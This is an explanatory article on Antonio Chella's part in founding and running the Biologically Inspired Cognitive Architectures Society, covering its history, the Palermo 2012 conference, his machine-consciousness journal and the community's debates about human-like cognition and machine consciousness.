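# Antonio Chella's role in the Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) community

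## What is the BICA community, and who is Antonio Chella?

The Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures (BICA) community is an international group of researchers who model artificial minds on human and animal ones. Its main institution is the BICA Society, a scientific nonprofit that formed in 2010 and runs a conference every year. Antonio Chella, a roboticist at the University of Palermo in Sicily, helped launch the society. He works on machine consciousness, a field in which researchers try to build conscious machines or to model consciousness in machines.

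### Cognitive architectures

A cognitive architecture is a general design for a mind in software or a robot. It specifies the mind's parts, such as memory and perception, and how they work together. This design stays the same even when the system's knowledge changes.

Suppose someone asks a household robot to bring a red cup. Perception converts the sound into words and the camera image into a list of objects. Working memory, a small store for whatever matters at the moment, holds the request and what the camera currently shows, which is a table and a plate but no cup. The robot searches long-term memory, which holds what it has learned over months, and finds that cups are in the cupboard beside the sink. The action part then uses the motors to move the robot toward the cupboard. Each movement changes the camera image, which updates working memory, and the cycle repeats until the person has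 the cup. With different knowledge in long-term memory, the same four parts could sort laundry. This generality separates a cognitive architecture from a program for a single job.

Architectures differ in details that the example skips, such as how the system chooses between competing actions, or whether it stores knowledge as explicit rules or as connection strengths in a network. Two well-known architectures are Soar, which Allen Newell and John Laird developed, and ACT-R, from John Anderson's group at Carnegie Mellon University.

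A biologically inspired cognitive architecture (also abbreviated BICA) takes formal mechanisms from computational models of human and animal cognition. Cognitive architectures may also draw on pure mathematics, physics or abstract theories of cognition, as the editors Alexei Samsonovich, Kamilla Jóhannsdóttir, Antonio Chella and Ben Goertzel note in the preface to IOS Press' *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2010* (2010), the proceedings of the society's first conference. The household robot would qualify as biologically inspired if its long-term memory worked like a model of the hippocampus, a brain structure involved in memory and navigation. The 2010 volume includes such a design, NeuroNavigator, by Giorgio Ascoli and Samsonovich, in which three layers of simulated neurons represent three regions of the hippocampus. To reach an object it has seen before, the agent recalls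 the moves available at its present location, selects one, and repeats this until it arrives.

The editors argued for copying biology on the grounds that brains are the only physical examples of the robustness, flexibility, scalability and consciousness they wanted from artificial intelligence. That is a good reason to study brains, but it doesn't settle how closely engineers should follow them. A position paper in the same volume objected that most models from cognitive neuroscience link physical phenomena directly to behaviour and omit the levels of organisation in between. It attributed this to the habit of equating computational units with neurons and synapses, and proposed intermediate layers of software instead.

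BICAs also serve two purposes. LIRIS, a computer science laboratory in Lyon, describes them as theoretical models for fields such as cognitive science and neuroscience, and as controllers for robots, game characters and other autonomous systems. These purposes can require different designs, because a controller can work without matching a mind the way a good theoretical model must.

### Mental functions and experience

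The word "consciousness" in the editors' list can refer to mental functions or to experience. A mental function is something a mind does, such as recognising a face, recalling a name or noticing an error. Observers can test for a function by checking whether a system performs it. Experience is what it is like to perceive or feel something, such as the way a burn hurts. Few people think a thermostat feels warm, even though it responds to heat.

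XCR-1, a robot described in the 2010 proceedings, illustrates the difference. It is a small three-wheeled machine built to test the Haikonen cognitive architecture, and it runs on groups of artificial neurons with no microprocessor or program. It has sensors for vision, sound, touch and shock, and its description glosses shock as "pain", in quotation marks. It also speaks about its current situation. An observer can establish that a shock changes the robot's behaviour and speech, but these changes don't show that the robot feels pain.

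Philosophers disagree about how deep this gap goes. Functionalists hold that a system with the right functional organisation would have experience because of that organisation. Their opponents answer that a complete account of the functions would still leave open whether the system feels anything, and they call the problem of explaining why it does the hard problem of consciousness. Some machine consciousness researchers model functions that accompany consciousness in people, such as attention or self-monitoring, and make no claim about experience. Others hope to produce experience itself. The programme of the society's 2015 conference, EasyChair's *BICA 2015* (2015), included a session on consciousness in which one team presented a robot brain made of modules called MoNADs. The team thought that such a module could become the core of consciousness, a much stronger claim than that it performs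 a useful function.

### From a DARPA programme to a society

The name BICA comes from a 2005 programme of the Information Processing Technology Office at the Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds research for the US Department of Defense. The first phase, from September 2005 to about October 2006, was meant to produce design ideas for biologically based architectures of human intelligence. In a second phase, due to begin in spring 2007, teams would have built working agents in a virtual environment, but DARPA ended the programme in 2006, reportedly because the plan looked too ambitious.

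The BICA Society's founders use the term in much the same sense as the DARPA programme did, but the editors of the IOS Press volume state that the society has no connection with DARPA and that many of the ideas in the book fall outside what DARPA had in mind.

The society grew more directly out of two academic meetings. The Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society for AI researchers, holds several small symposia each autumn, and one of those in 2008 was about BICA. dblp's bibliographic record, *AAAI Fall Symposium 2008*, places it in Arlington, Virginia, from 7 to 9 November. Samsonovich, then at George Mason University, and Shane Mueller of the research firm Klein Associates wrote the preface to the papers.

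In *Toward a Growing Computational Replica of the Human Mind*, Samsonovich and Mueller argued that the AI of the time could beat people at narrow tasks but was brittle and could fail in an unexpected domain. They thought that adding one narrow ability after another would take great effort each time and never reach a human level. They proposed instead a system that sets its own learning goals and develops its own skills, so that it needs less human effort over time. Researchers would have to find the "critical mass", the smallest set of abilities from which such growth can start, and the "ladder", the sequence of goals that the system would then work through. Success would be measured by how fast the effort needed for each new human-level ability fell.

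Samsonovich and Mueller turned to biology because the human brain was the only system known to grow in this way. They rightly presented their conclusion as a hope, since one working example shows that something is possible, but not that its mechanism is the only one or the most efficient. They also suggested reading "biologically inspired" as "biologically constrained", meaning that facts about the brain would narrow the range of designs worth trying.

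A large group of contributors wrote about language, and others wrote about emotion or tutoring software. Chella and his co-authors appear among those who modelled human-like memory and learning. The organisers also set aside three panels for open questions, including how to take an agent from a simple egg hunt to general human intelligence.

AAAI hosted a second BICA symposium in 2009, with similar content. In 2010 Samsonovich guest-edited a special issue on BICAs for the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, an early sign of how close BICA research and machine consciousness were. The organisers also left the AAAI framework that year and set up their own society. The society held its first conference, which was also its first annual meeting, in Washington, DC, on 13 and 14 November 2010, according to dblp's *BICA 2010*.

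Samsonovich was the founding president of the society and the founding chair of the conference series, according to his biography, Underline's *Alexei Samsonovich*. He had earned a doctorate in applied mathematics at the University of Arizona with a computational study of the hippocampus, and since 2015 he has been a professor at the National Research Nuclear University MEPhI in Moscow. The society's stated purpose, in *Introducing the BICA Society*, is to promote the study of BICAs across disciplines, and in particular to help a single, generally accepted framework emerge for designing, describing and building human-level cognitive architectures. The field had some need for such a framework, as the 2010 editors conceded in their preface that BICA systems' practical abilities were still relatively undeveloped and that it was not always clear how one researcher's ideas related to another's.

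### Four research goals

A common framework was also hard to reach because people came to the field for different reasons. The editors of the IOS Press volume distinguish four goals and find all four in its papers.

The first is to simulate human behaviour accurately, either to understand the mind or for uses such as education, entertainment and military training. One group in the volume modelled which parts of a picture draw the eye, then compared the model's output with recordings of where people looked.

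The second is modelling the brain itself, down to neurons and below. James Albus described the visual cortex as a hierarchy of small computing units, each made up of cortical columns and the structures beneath them, and suggested that engineers might soon be able to reverse engineer human vision.

Researchers with the third goal want artificial systems that do practical tasks only people could do in 2010, especially tasks that involve dealing with people. A team at the University of Hertfordshire's Robot House gave a domestic robot a memory for its user's preferences and used that memory to change the robot's behaviour over the long term.

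The fourth goal is general intelligence, meaning software that can handle many kinds of problems, is not built for a single application, and does not need to imitate people closely. The editors also suggest, as the 2008 preface did, that builders might not have to engineer every part of a mature mind. They could work out how cognition develops, start with something simple, and teach it like a child.

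These goals call for different tests. A model that makes the same mistakes as people is a success for a psychologist, but those mistakes are a problem in a domestic robot that has to be reliable. A faithful simulation of the cortex may do nothing useful for years. It is therefore hard to infer from membership of the BICA community what a researcher is trying to build, or whether consciousness matters to the project. However, the society later adopted a shared aim, the BICA Challenge of building a computational equivalent of the human mind.

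### The conference and the journal

The conference has met every year since 2010. After two years in Washington it moved to Palermo in 2012, with Chella as chair, and has since been held in cities including Kyiv, Lyon, Moscow, Prague and Ningbo. Mexico has become a frequent host. The BICA Society's call for papers, *BICA 2025*, set the 16th meeting for 6 to 10 August 2025 in Puerto Vallarta. Samsonovich, Ramos and Liu (2026) edited the proceedings, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2025*, whose first volume alone runs to more than 500 pages. The society's *BICA 2026* announced the 17th meeting for 9 to 12 September 2026 at the Marist University of Merida, in Yucatán, with talks both in person and online.

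The community's subject has widened over time. Recent calls expand the abbreviation as "brain-inspired" as well as "biologically inspired", and BICA Society's *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures* lists large language models among the topics for the 2025 meeting, alongside older interests such as cognitive robotics, emotions and consciousness.

The society also had a journal, *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, which later merged into Elsevier's *Cognitive Systems Research*. That journal still has a BICA section, with Samsonovich as editor-in-chief, and the conference's programme committee can recommend papers for the journal instead of the Springer proceedings.

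### Antonio Chella

Chella is Professor of Robotics at the University of Palermo and directs the RoboticsLab in its Department of Engineering. He was born in Florence in 1961, studied electronic engineering at Palermo, and completed a doctorate in 1993 with a thesis on neural networks for robot vision; he became a professor of robotics at Palermo in 2001, according to Conscious Robots' *Antonio Chella*. That biography gives cognitive architectures for robots and machine consciousness as his research interests. A later biography, *Antonio Chella* by ICAR-CNR, an institute of Italy's National Research Council, credits him with more than 200 publications and with editorial posts at journals and book series on robot consciousness, computational creativity, cognitive science and artificial intelligence.

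## What did Chella do for the BICA Society and its conference?

Most of Chella's documented work for the BICA Society dates from 2010 to 2012. He co-wrote the paper that announced the society, co-edited its first proceedings and chaired its third conference, in Palermo. During those years he was also editor-in-chief of a journal on machine consciousness that published BICA research.

### The founding year

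The two-page announcement, *Introducing the BICA Society*, appears near the end of the 2010 proceedings, published by IOS Press. Samsonovich is the first author, followed by Kamilla Jóhannsdóttir (a psychologist in Iceland), Andrea Stocco (who models the brain's basal ganglia) and Chella. The announcement is the only entry under the heading "Manifesto" in the table of contents.

As well as a statement of purpose, the manifesto included a forecast that robots with general-purpose human-level intelligence would become available in the coming years. Chella, Pirrone and colleagues (2012) recalled this forecast in their preface to *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2012*, the proceedings of the Palermo meeting. They concluded that scientists from different disciplines had to work together, and that they should study the ethical problems along with the technical ones.

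Chella is one of four authors on the two-page paper, which shows that he backed the society's aims from the start but not how much of the wording was his. He was probably also a founding member of the society. He and his co-editors say the list of founding members is too long to print, and they give the title "President and Founder" only to Samsonovich.

Editing the proceedings was a larger job. The volume, published by IOS Press, has 33 conference papers and extended abstracts, including one by Chella and three colleagues on a humanoid robot that expresses emotions. It ends with a fifty-page review by Samsonovich, intended as a step toward a unified catalogue of existing cognitive architectures. Chella and his three fellow editors wrote in the preface that the founding members wanted the new society to become a main vehicle for developing and spreading BICA research.

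### Bringing the conference to Palermo

Chella chaired BICA 2012, the society's first conference outside the United States. Jóhannsdóttir and Roberto Pirrone, a colleague of Chella's at the University of Palermo, chaired the programme, and Rosario Sorbello, also of Palermo, chaired the local organisation. The conference chair is usually responsible for the whole event, while the programme chairs oversee how papers are selected.

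Chella and colleagues say the society chose the city to recognise the support it had received from Chella's RoboticsLab. They do not specify what kind of support this was, and theirs is the hosts' own account, since three of the four editors worked in Palermo. Even so, it is the clearest evidence that Chella's group had helped the society before the conference, beyond his own writing and editing.

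On 10 January 2012 Mary-Anne Williams, a professor at the University of Technology, Sydney, and a member of the organising committee, posted the call for papers to a mailing list for AI researchers. *CFP BICA 2012* (Williams, 2012) listed 13 suggested topics, including "machine consciousness and BICA", the sense of presence in artefacts, realistic neural networks, emotional competence and language acquisition. Authors could send research papers of up to six pages, position papers of up to two, or abstracts. Submissions were due by 1 June, and the organisers planned to announce their decisions by the end of that month.

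The venue was the Grand Hotel Piazza Borsa in the centre of Palermo. The organisers scheduled workshops and a reception for 31 October, talks in two parallel tracks for 1 and 2 November, and an excursion around Palermo for 3 November. The excursion is probably why some accounts give 2 November as the last day of the conference and others give 3 November.

Researchers from more than 20 countries sent in 80 submissions. The programme committee accepted 44 papers and 7 extended abstracts, about 64% of the total. Another 15 contributions were invited, bringing the volume to 66 entries, nearly twice the 35 in the 2010 proceedings. This comparison only roughly indicates growth, because many entries are short, including 11 of the 15 invited ones, which fill no more than two pages each. Springer published the book on 29 September, a month before the meeting, so its figures describe the programme,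 not attendance.

Williams's call listed seven confirmed speakers, and the programme had eight more invited contributions by the time the book came out. The final list included the Heidelberg physicist Karlheinz Meier; the Japanese roboticist Hiroshi Ishiguro, known for androids that closely resemble people; and Christian Lebiere of Carnegie Mellon University, one of the main developers of ACT-R. Chella co-wrote one paper in the volume with Ishiguro and another with Kristinn Thórisson of Reykjavik University, who also gave an invited talk. These working ties may have helped bring the two to Palermo, although both had good reasons of their own to attend a conference on human-like AI.

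Chella's colleagues did much of the practical work. His department organised the meeting in cooperation with the society. The local committee had 11 members, eight from the university and three from the Palermo branch of ICAR-CNR, a research institute with which Chella is also affiliated. The six sponsors were the university, ICAR-CNR, the society, a European Union research project called HumanObs, a university centre for knowledge technologies and a company called Informamuse. The city, the province, the Sicilian parliament, the regional government and Italy's national AI association also supported the meeting.

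Chella had less formal control over which papers were accepted. He was not on the programme committee, which had about 120 members, nine of them from his university. Many of the others came from American universities, military laboratories and companies such as Raytheon and Lockheed Martin. With a committee that large and varied, the accepted papers are unlikely to have reflected only one laboratory's interests.

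In the preface, Chella and his co-editors also argued that the society was needed because no single laboratory, however large, could meet the BICA Challenge, which they compared with the Apollo programme and the Human Genome Project. Researchers in different fields were already contributing to the goal, sometimes without knowing it, but they used different scientific languages. The editors expected the society's planned common framework to help these researchers understand one another and share tools and results. The comparison is a little generous, since Apollo and the genome project had large public budgets and clear end points, while the BICA Society had an annual conference and its members were still working out what their goal meant.

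### The machine consciousness researchers

The conference also had an organising committee of 19 people, separate from the local one. Eight of them worked on machine consciousness:

- Igor Aleksander of Imperial College London
- Raúl Arrabales of the Universidad Carlos III in Madrid
- Stan Franklin of the University of Memphis
- Pentti Haikonen of the University of Illinois at Springfield, who designed the robot XCR-1
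- Owen Holland of the University of Sussex
- Riccardo Manzotti of IULM University in Milan
- Ricardo Sanz of the Universidad Politécnica de Madrid
- Junichi Takeno of Meiji University in Japan

Four of the eight (Aleksander, Arrabales, Haikonen and Sanz) also contributed invited papers. Only four invited papers in the volume run to more than two pages. Aleksander, Arrabales and Haikonen wrote or co-wrote three of them, and Samsonovich wrote the other. So machine consciousness was prominent at Palermo, at least among the organisers and invited speakers.

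There is no record of who chose the committee's members or the speakers. Chella may have, given his field and his position as chair, but several of these researchers had come to BICA meetings before he chaired one. Aleksander and Arrabales both had papers at the 2009 symposium, a year before the BICA Society was set up. Arrabales's paper was about how to measure the cognitive power of machine consciousness systems. At the same meeting, Bernard Baars, known for the global workspace theory of consciousness, asked whether consciousness has a computational function. Haikonen and Manzotti published in the 2010 proceedings. Samsonovich, who had co-edited the 2009 papers and was president of the society in 2012, also knew this group's work and could have invited them himself.

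The other 11 committee members also had varied interests, and included Lebiere, the roboticist Ronald Arkin, and Stephen Grossberg, a pioneer of neural network models of the brain. Grossberg was not on the list that Williams circulated in January, so the organisers were still adding people after that. Chella may well have recruited some of the eight, but they could easily have joined without his help.

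### The journals

Chella also reached the same researchers as a journal editor. World Scientific launched the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* in 2009 with him as founding editor-in-chief. According to the announcement, Conscious Robots' *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*, a new journal was needed because work on conscious machines was scattered across many publications that often had little to do with each other. Because the topic was still highly controversial, every issue was meant to combine "provocative theories" with testable models.

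The first issue came out in June 2009. According to Conscious Robots' *First Issue of the IJMC*, contributors included Chella, Samsonovich and four people who later joined the eight on the Palermo committee: Aleksander, Franklin, Manzotti and Sanz. Much of the network that met in Palermo was therefore publishing in Chella's journal before the society existed.

Samsonovich guest-edited the journal's fourth issue, dated December 2010, which Conscious Robots (2010) announced as a special issue of selected BICA papers. A guest editor normally runs a single issue with the editor-in-chief's agreement. Within about a month, Chella appeared as co-editor of the proceedings of Samsonovich's conference, and Samsonovich appeared as guest editor of an issue of Chella's journal. This is good evidence that they worked together, though it doesn't establish which of them proposed the special issue.

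They planned a similar arrangement for Palermo. Papers would appear first in the Springer proceedings, and selected ones would then go to either the society's own journal or the *International Journal of Machine Consciousness*. Williams listed both journals in the January call for papers.

The *International Journal of Machine Consciousness* stopped appearing after its sixth volume, in 2014. World Scientific revived it in 2020 as the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence and Consciousness*, continuing the numbering with volume 7, and Chella was again editor-in-chief. World Scientific's *Editorial Board*, a list from his time in the post, includes 29 other people on the advisory or editorial boards. Eight of them, including Haikonen, Manzotti, Sanz and Takeno, had served on a BICA 2012 committee. Two of the eight, Arianna Pipitone and Valeria Seidita, were Chella's colleagues at Palermo and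 had helped with the local organisation.

Chella no longer runs the journal. Ryota Kanai, who heads the Japanese research company Araya and was previously on the editorial board, became editor-in-chief in 2025, as Kanai (2025) announced on 2 August. The journal mattered to the BICA Society because some people were involved in both and because it published BICA papers under Chella, but it was never the society's official publication.

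### After 2012

Chella's name is much harder to find among the society's organisers after Palermo, and he is not known to have held elected office in the society. He also did not edit the proceedings of several later conferences whose editors are on record. Samsonovich and Robertson (2014) edited *5th Annual International Conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, which contains the papers from the meeting in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Samsonovich and Klimov (2017) edited *7th Annual International Conference on Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures*, from the 2016 meeting in New York, and Samsonovich was again an editor in 2025. The BICA Society listed Samsonovich, Félix Ramos, J. Antonio Cervantes and Tingting Liu as contacts for the 2026 meeting in Mérida.

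Chella could also have reviewed papers or sat on a committee in any of these years, since editors and contacts are only a few of the people who run a conference. The 2014 conference invited papers for a symposium on robot consciousness, which looks like his kind of project. The call, PhilEvents' *Toward Self-Conscious Robotics*, lists sessions on theories of consciousness, machine models and self-consciousness in robots, but no organiser. Manzotti and others in the community had the same interests, so the subject alone is weak evidence that Chella organised it.

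He did remain active in related research communities. In 2013 he was on the organising committee of an AAAI symposium on integrated cognition, which Lebiere co-chaired. USC's *Organizing Committee* also lists John Laird, the co-developer of Soar, and Goertzel, Chella's fellow editor from 2010. The symposium involved some of the same people as the BICA Society and dealt with the closely related question of how to combine separate mental abilities in one system, though it was not a Society event.

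Palermo's connection with the society also continued through Sorbello, the local chair in 2012. *Editorial* (Sorbello, 2021) introduces a special issue of *Cognitive Systems Research* with papers from the 2019 conference. Sorbello was guest editor of the issue without Chella, though the two had worked together on humanoid robots since at least 2010.

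## How did the community treat human-like cognition and consciousness?

Chella, Lebiere, Samsonovich and David Noelle of the University of California, Merced, proposed a social test for human-level intelligence in *On a Roadmap to Biologically Inspired Cognitive Agents* (2011). An artificial agent would pass only if a human community could accept and trust it as an equal member, or "person". Such an agent could, for example, win a political election against human candidates. The researchers called this the BICA Challenge.

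The paper appeared in *Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2011*, the proceedings of the society's second conference, edited by Samsonovich and Jóhannsdóttir (2011). They arranged the main papers alphabetically by first author, but Chella's starts as late as page 453, so it was probably in the manifesto section near the end, which would suit a paper that sets a goal for the field. The editors also thanked Chella for serving on that year's core organising committee.

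### Two versions of the BICA Challenge

Most of the society's other texts describe the Challenge as creating a computational equivalent of the human mind. That goal differs from gaining people's trust, because people might trust an agent that works nothing like a brain and shun a perfect replica of a human mind.

Both ideas are older than the 2011 paper. In 2008 Samsonovich and Mueller wanted a computational equivalent of the human mind and hoped for machines that would be partners instead of tools, and useful members of society. The call for the Palermo conference, which Williams circulated in January 2012, combined the two ideas. Researchers were to create an equivalent of the human mind by developing agents that society can accept and trust on equal terms with humans. Chella and colleagues defined the Challenge only as creating the computational equivalent in their preface to the Palermo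 proceedings later that year. Chella therefore put his name to both versions within about a year.

The wording of the community's goal kept changing. In *BICA 2013*, the call for the Kyiv meeting, Samsonovich (2013) described agents and robots that people would trust "as partners in various roles", and dropped the demand for equality. For the 2015 conference, the organisers at LIRIS described the Challenge as replicating natural intelligence, specifically the higher cognitive abilities of the human mind. The 2018 conference was open to any work that might "make machines our friends or understand how the mind works", according to its description in ISTINA, a Russian research database. In its 2026 call, the BICA Society sets the goal of replicating "all essential aspects of the human mind" in computers. The call doesn't specify which aspects are essential, or whether experience is one of them.

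### What acceptance would show

The social test has some appeal because a community that lives with an agent for years sees it in many more situations than any laboratory examiner could, and people don't usually trust an agent because of one skill. But acceptance only reflects what people believe about the agent, and they could be wrong in either direction.

Suppose a town trusts a robot enough to elect it mayor, because it has kept its promises and comforted people in trouble. The townspeople would have the same reasons to vote for it whether or not it felt anything, so the election wouldn't show whether it has experience. The 2011 test is about intelligence and doesn't claim to detect experience. It also makes acceptance a requirement, not a proof. Still, the word "person" suggests more than intelligence, since people usually think of a person as someone who can be hurt.

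The requirement is also open to doubt, since a community might reject an agent for how it looks or who made it, even if the agent meets every functional standard. Human communities have often refused equal membership to other people, who had human-level intelligence. The test is also hard to fail unless someone specifies which communities count and how long the agent has to win them over, because a defender could dismiss rejection by a single prejudiced town on the grounds that the agent only has to be one that a community *can* accept.

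A mayoral primary in Wyoming in August 2024 illustrates how little an election reveals about intelligence. According to GZERO Media's *The AI who lost an election*, a candidate named Miller promised to be the "humble meat avatar" of a chatbot called VIC and let it make all the decisions. Miller and VIC received 327 of 11,036 votes, about 3%, and came fourth out of six. Finishing ahead of two candidates does not show that VIC was more intelligent than they were. Voters were also choosing a man who had promised to obey a chatbot, rather than the chatbot itself, and OpenAI had cut off VIC's access to its service for breaking its rules on political campaigning.

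### Judges who see minds everywhere

In an invited paper at Palermo, Raúl Arrabales, Agapito Ledezma and Araceli Sanchis discussed the Turing test, in which a judge holds a text conversation with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. They warned that judges are biased by their own theory of mind, the ability to attribute thoughts and intentions to others. In a short, simple task, people easily see intentions in nearly random actions, so even those who deal with an agent directly may misjudge it.

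Arrabales and colleagues distinguished believability from indistinguishability. An agent is believable if it does a particular task as a person would. It is indistinguishable only if it keeps this up across different tasks and surroundings, with a consistent personality. A video game character that ducks behind a wall under fire may be believable for a few seconds, but players will notice if it ducks behind the same wall every time. Arrabales and colleagues recommended long observation, varied tasks and many judges, which would also improve the BICA Challenge.

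They also recommended designing tests around ConsScale, a scale of cognitive development they had created. Its main levels run from 2, for agents that only react, to 11, for "super-conscious" ones, with human-like agents at level 10. The scale includes more than 120 dependencies between skills. For example, recognising oneself in a mirror depends on having an accurate, up-to-date map of one's own body. An examiner can therefore change a robot's body between mirror tests to see whether it still recognises itself. A robot with a pre-programmed response would fail this test.

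As evidence for ConsScale, Arrabales and colleagues used BotPrize, a competition in which people play a shooting game against each other and against software "bots", and vote on which opponents are human. In 2010 the winning bot, CC-Bot2, which came from Arrabales's group, achieved a humanness rating of 31.8%. The next three scored 27.2%, 23.3% and 17.7%. Arrabales and colleagues reported a clear correlation between these ratings and ConsScale scores, but their data are too limited to show one. They compared only four bots, all near the bottom of a scale that goes up to 1,000, and the bot with the highest ConsScale score, 0.26, came third in the competition.

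ConsScale also defines consciousness as a "super-function" that combines many cognitive skills. A high score would be good evidence of those skills, but evidence of experience only for someone who already believes the skills produce it.

### What existing architectures lacked

Samsonovich (2013) came closest to answering the worry that people might reject a capable agent. In *Extending Cognitive Architectures*, his invited paper for Palermo, he asked which features an agent needs before people will accept it as a cognitively "equal" mind. He concluded that human-level emotional intelligence is one of them, because without it people wouldn't find the agent believable or feel that someone was there. If he is right, people's rejection of an agent may reveal that it lacks an ability. This answer is only partial, because it doesn't help an agent that has every ability and still meets prejudice.

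Much of the paper is about three weaknesses in existing architectures, with Soar as the main example:

- **Memory of events.** Soar stores snapshots of its working memory and can retrieve them later. Human memories change each time a person recalls them, and people also remember things they have only imagined, such as a future they hope for. Samsonovich thought that an agent should store its goals in this form, as imagined situations that it can re-examine and revise.
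- **Goals.** Agents that appeared to choose their own goals were usually working out steps toward a permanent goal that their designers had supplied.
- **Emotion.** Soar reduces its appraisal of a situation to a single overall value, which it can use as a reward signal for learning. One value can't represent an emotion such as jealousy, which involves several people and what each of them feels.

Samsonovich proposed to fix the second and third problems together. The agent would start with very basic concepts that all languages share, such as "want", "have" and "move", and combine them into possible goals, such as exploring a place or possessing an object. It would then use a system of values to choose among the goals. It would acquire new values through "moral schemas", which represent trust, shame or resentment by recognising patterns in how people and agents appraise one another. For instance,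 an agent might recognise that someone it trusted has let it down, and then value reliability more.

He saw this as part of the "critical mass" that he and Mueller had called for in 2008. By 2012 he had defined critical mass more exactly, as the smallest architecture and stock of initial knowledge that would let an agent learn as much as a typical person in similar circumstances, with teachers if necessary. He argued that it must include emotional intelligence, because an agent without values can't sensibly choose what to learn next. The argument is plausible, but the paper contains no experiment, and an agent might manage with much simpler values than a human's.

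Samsonovich suggested a way to measure acceptance. *Researcher proposes social emotions test for artificial intelligence* (2016), a press release from his university, describes a computer game in which a person and a program control virtual characters. The characters can hit or push each other, say hello, step aside, or help each other out of a trap. The program does well if players want to rescue it before they rescue an average human player. Researchers would also record statistics on how the program and the person behave, and would eventually expect the two sets to match.

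The game is more informative than an election, because party loyalty and ballot rules play no part in it. But people may rescue a character only because it has been helpful to them. The game measures whom people choose to save, so it can't show whether an AI really experiences emotions, although the university presented it as a way to find out.

Other speakers at Palermo disagreed about how much of the brain's physical detail an architecture needs. Giorgio Ascoli suggested that the branching shape of neurons may be essential. New connections can form only between branches that are already close together, which might explain why people remember a fact better when they know something about the subject. Christian Lebiere preferred to combine levels of description, citing SAL, which uses ACT-R for high-level control and the neural network model Leabra for perception. Neither talk was about consciousness,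 and most of the programme wasn't either. Of the 66 titles in the Palermo proceedings, three mention consciousness and two more mention self-awareness.

### Aleksander and Morton on being conscious of a world

Igor Aleksander and Helen Morton wrote one of the three. They wanted to make the hard problem of consciousness manageable by asking how a machine, A, becomes conscious of a world, B, instead of "how do I become conscious of anything?" Engineers can describe both A and B from the outside, so they can at least start to design an answer.

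Aleksander and Morton didn't think ordinary machine learning was enough for consciousness. They imagined a planetary rover that has learned to avoid rocks by storing labelled pictures, each with an instruction such as "move 30 degrees right". They argued that the rover isn't conscious of the rock, though an observer might say it is, because it only retrieves recordings and follows a method that a programmer thought appropriate. They believed that conscious states must be active states of a network that represent the world because of how the network acquired them.

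Aleksander and Morton produce such states through iconic learning. During training, each artificial neuron receives an extra input that samples one point of the incoming picture and sets the neuron to that value, so the network's internal state becomes a copy of the picture. Training also makes this state an attractor, a stable pattern that the network returns to when it receives a similar input. They trained a network of 10,000 neurons on pictures of six politicians, then gave it a very noisy version of one picture. When each neuron had 30 connections to the input and 30 to other neurons, the network settled into the clean picture and held it even after noise had replaced the input, but it failed with 10 of each.

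Since the training was the same in both cases, something about the connections must matter too. Aleksander and Morton turned to the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi's information integration theory. According to this theory, a conscious state has to rule out a vast number of alternatives and form a whole that doesn't divide into independent parts. They then described a machine that explores a world through a small movable window. At each step it learns what it sees, along with the time, and then moves the window. Because the time is always different, no two states are the same, and they argued that with enough connections the states would also be integrated. They ended by challenging readers to explain why such a machine is not conscious of its world.

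Adding the time makes every state unique, but it would do the same for entries in a ship's log. Whether the states are indivisible depends on the connections, and the authors assert that they are without measuring it. They also admit that it may only be possible to judge whether a mechanism is the right one from the first-person point of view, which is the part of the problem their new question was meant to avoid. The paper makes a better case for how a machine could build a unified picture of its surroundings than for the machine having any experience of them.

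### Haikonen on robots that feel

Pentti Haikonen thought the question of first-person experience was unavoidable. In his Palermo paper, he argued that a robot could imitate human thinking very well and still experience nothing. He held that consciousness consists of perception with qualia, the felt qualities of things, such as the redness of red or the hurt of a pain.

Haikonen began with the fact that the brain has no sensors for its own neurons, so people perceive a red cup on a table or a pain in a finger, never the neurons firing. He concluded that the signals in perception can only appear to the mind as qualities of the outside world or the body. He also argued that because most brain activity doesn't appear to the mind at all, being made of living cells can't be enough to produce experience, and a machine with the right kind of perception might have it too.

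Thoughts seem to be an exception, since they don't come through the senses. Haikonen's solution was a feedback loop that returns the results of thinking to the circuits for perception. A person then "hears" a thought as silent speech, or "sees" it as a faint image. He noted that several researchers, including Chella, had proposed such loops.

Haikonen's most controversial claim was that no program could ever be conscious. He argued that qualia are direct, since pain hurts without anyone having to look up what it means, while programs work with symbols, which always need interpretation. If he is right, most of the architectures in the BICA community, including Soar and ACT-R, could never have experience, even if they worked well enough to pass the 2011 test and win the election.

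Haikonen built his robot XCR-1 to try out the alternative. He explained in his abstract for the 2010 IOS Press proceedings that the robot has a separate feedback loop for each sense, and that the loops are connected so a signal in one can evoke an associated signal in another. A sound can become a word when the robot hears it while perceiving an object, because the two signals become linked and the sound alone can later evoke the object. By 2012 XCR-1 could recognise a few spoken words and learn from reward and punishment, which put it into states equivalent to pleasure and pain. It then sought or avoided whatever it associated with those states. The hardware was very basic because nobody made suitable neuron chips.

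Haikonen wrote that XCR-1 met certain requirements for consciousness to a minimal degree, including feedback loops for introspection and a sense of its own body, but he didn't claim that it was conscious. He was right to be cautious. The robot shows that the associative design works, but a conventional robot could probably do most of the same things.

Haikonen reasons that neural signals can't appear to the mind as neural signals, so they must appear as qualities. But he assumes that they appear as something at all, and explaining why they do is the hard problem. His case against programs is also doubtful. An engineer could simulate XCR-1's circuits on a digital computer, signal by signal, and the simulated robot could learn and speak in the same way. Haikonen answered that programs can't fully reproduce the circuits' properties and would lose the benefit of parallel processing. Parallel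 processing affects speed, but he doesn't show why it should affect whether a robot feels pain.

The third paper, Yasuo Kinouchi and Yoshihiro Kato's *A Model of Primitive Consciousness Based on System-Level Learning Activity in Autonomous Adaptation*, was on a simpler kind of consciousness. As the title indicates, they linked it to how a whole system learns as it adapts on its own. Aleksander and Morton had started from integrated states and Haikonen from qualia, so the researchers who took consciousness most seriously had no common theory of it.

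### Consciousness in the calls for papers

The community was discussing human-like cognition and consciousness well before Palermo. Conscious Robots' *BICA. Biologically Inspired Cognitive Architectures 2009* reproduces the call for the second AAAI symposium, whose topics included the physical support of conscious experience, the emergent self and self-awareness in artefacts. In 2010 the editors of the first conference proceedings, including Chella, described a cognitive architecture as a framework for designing "intelligent and even conscious agents".

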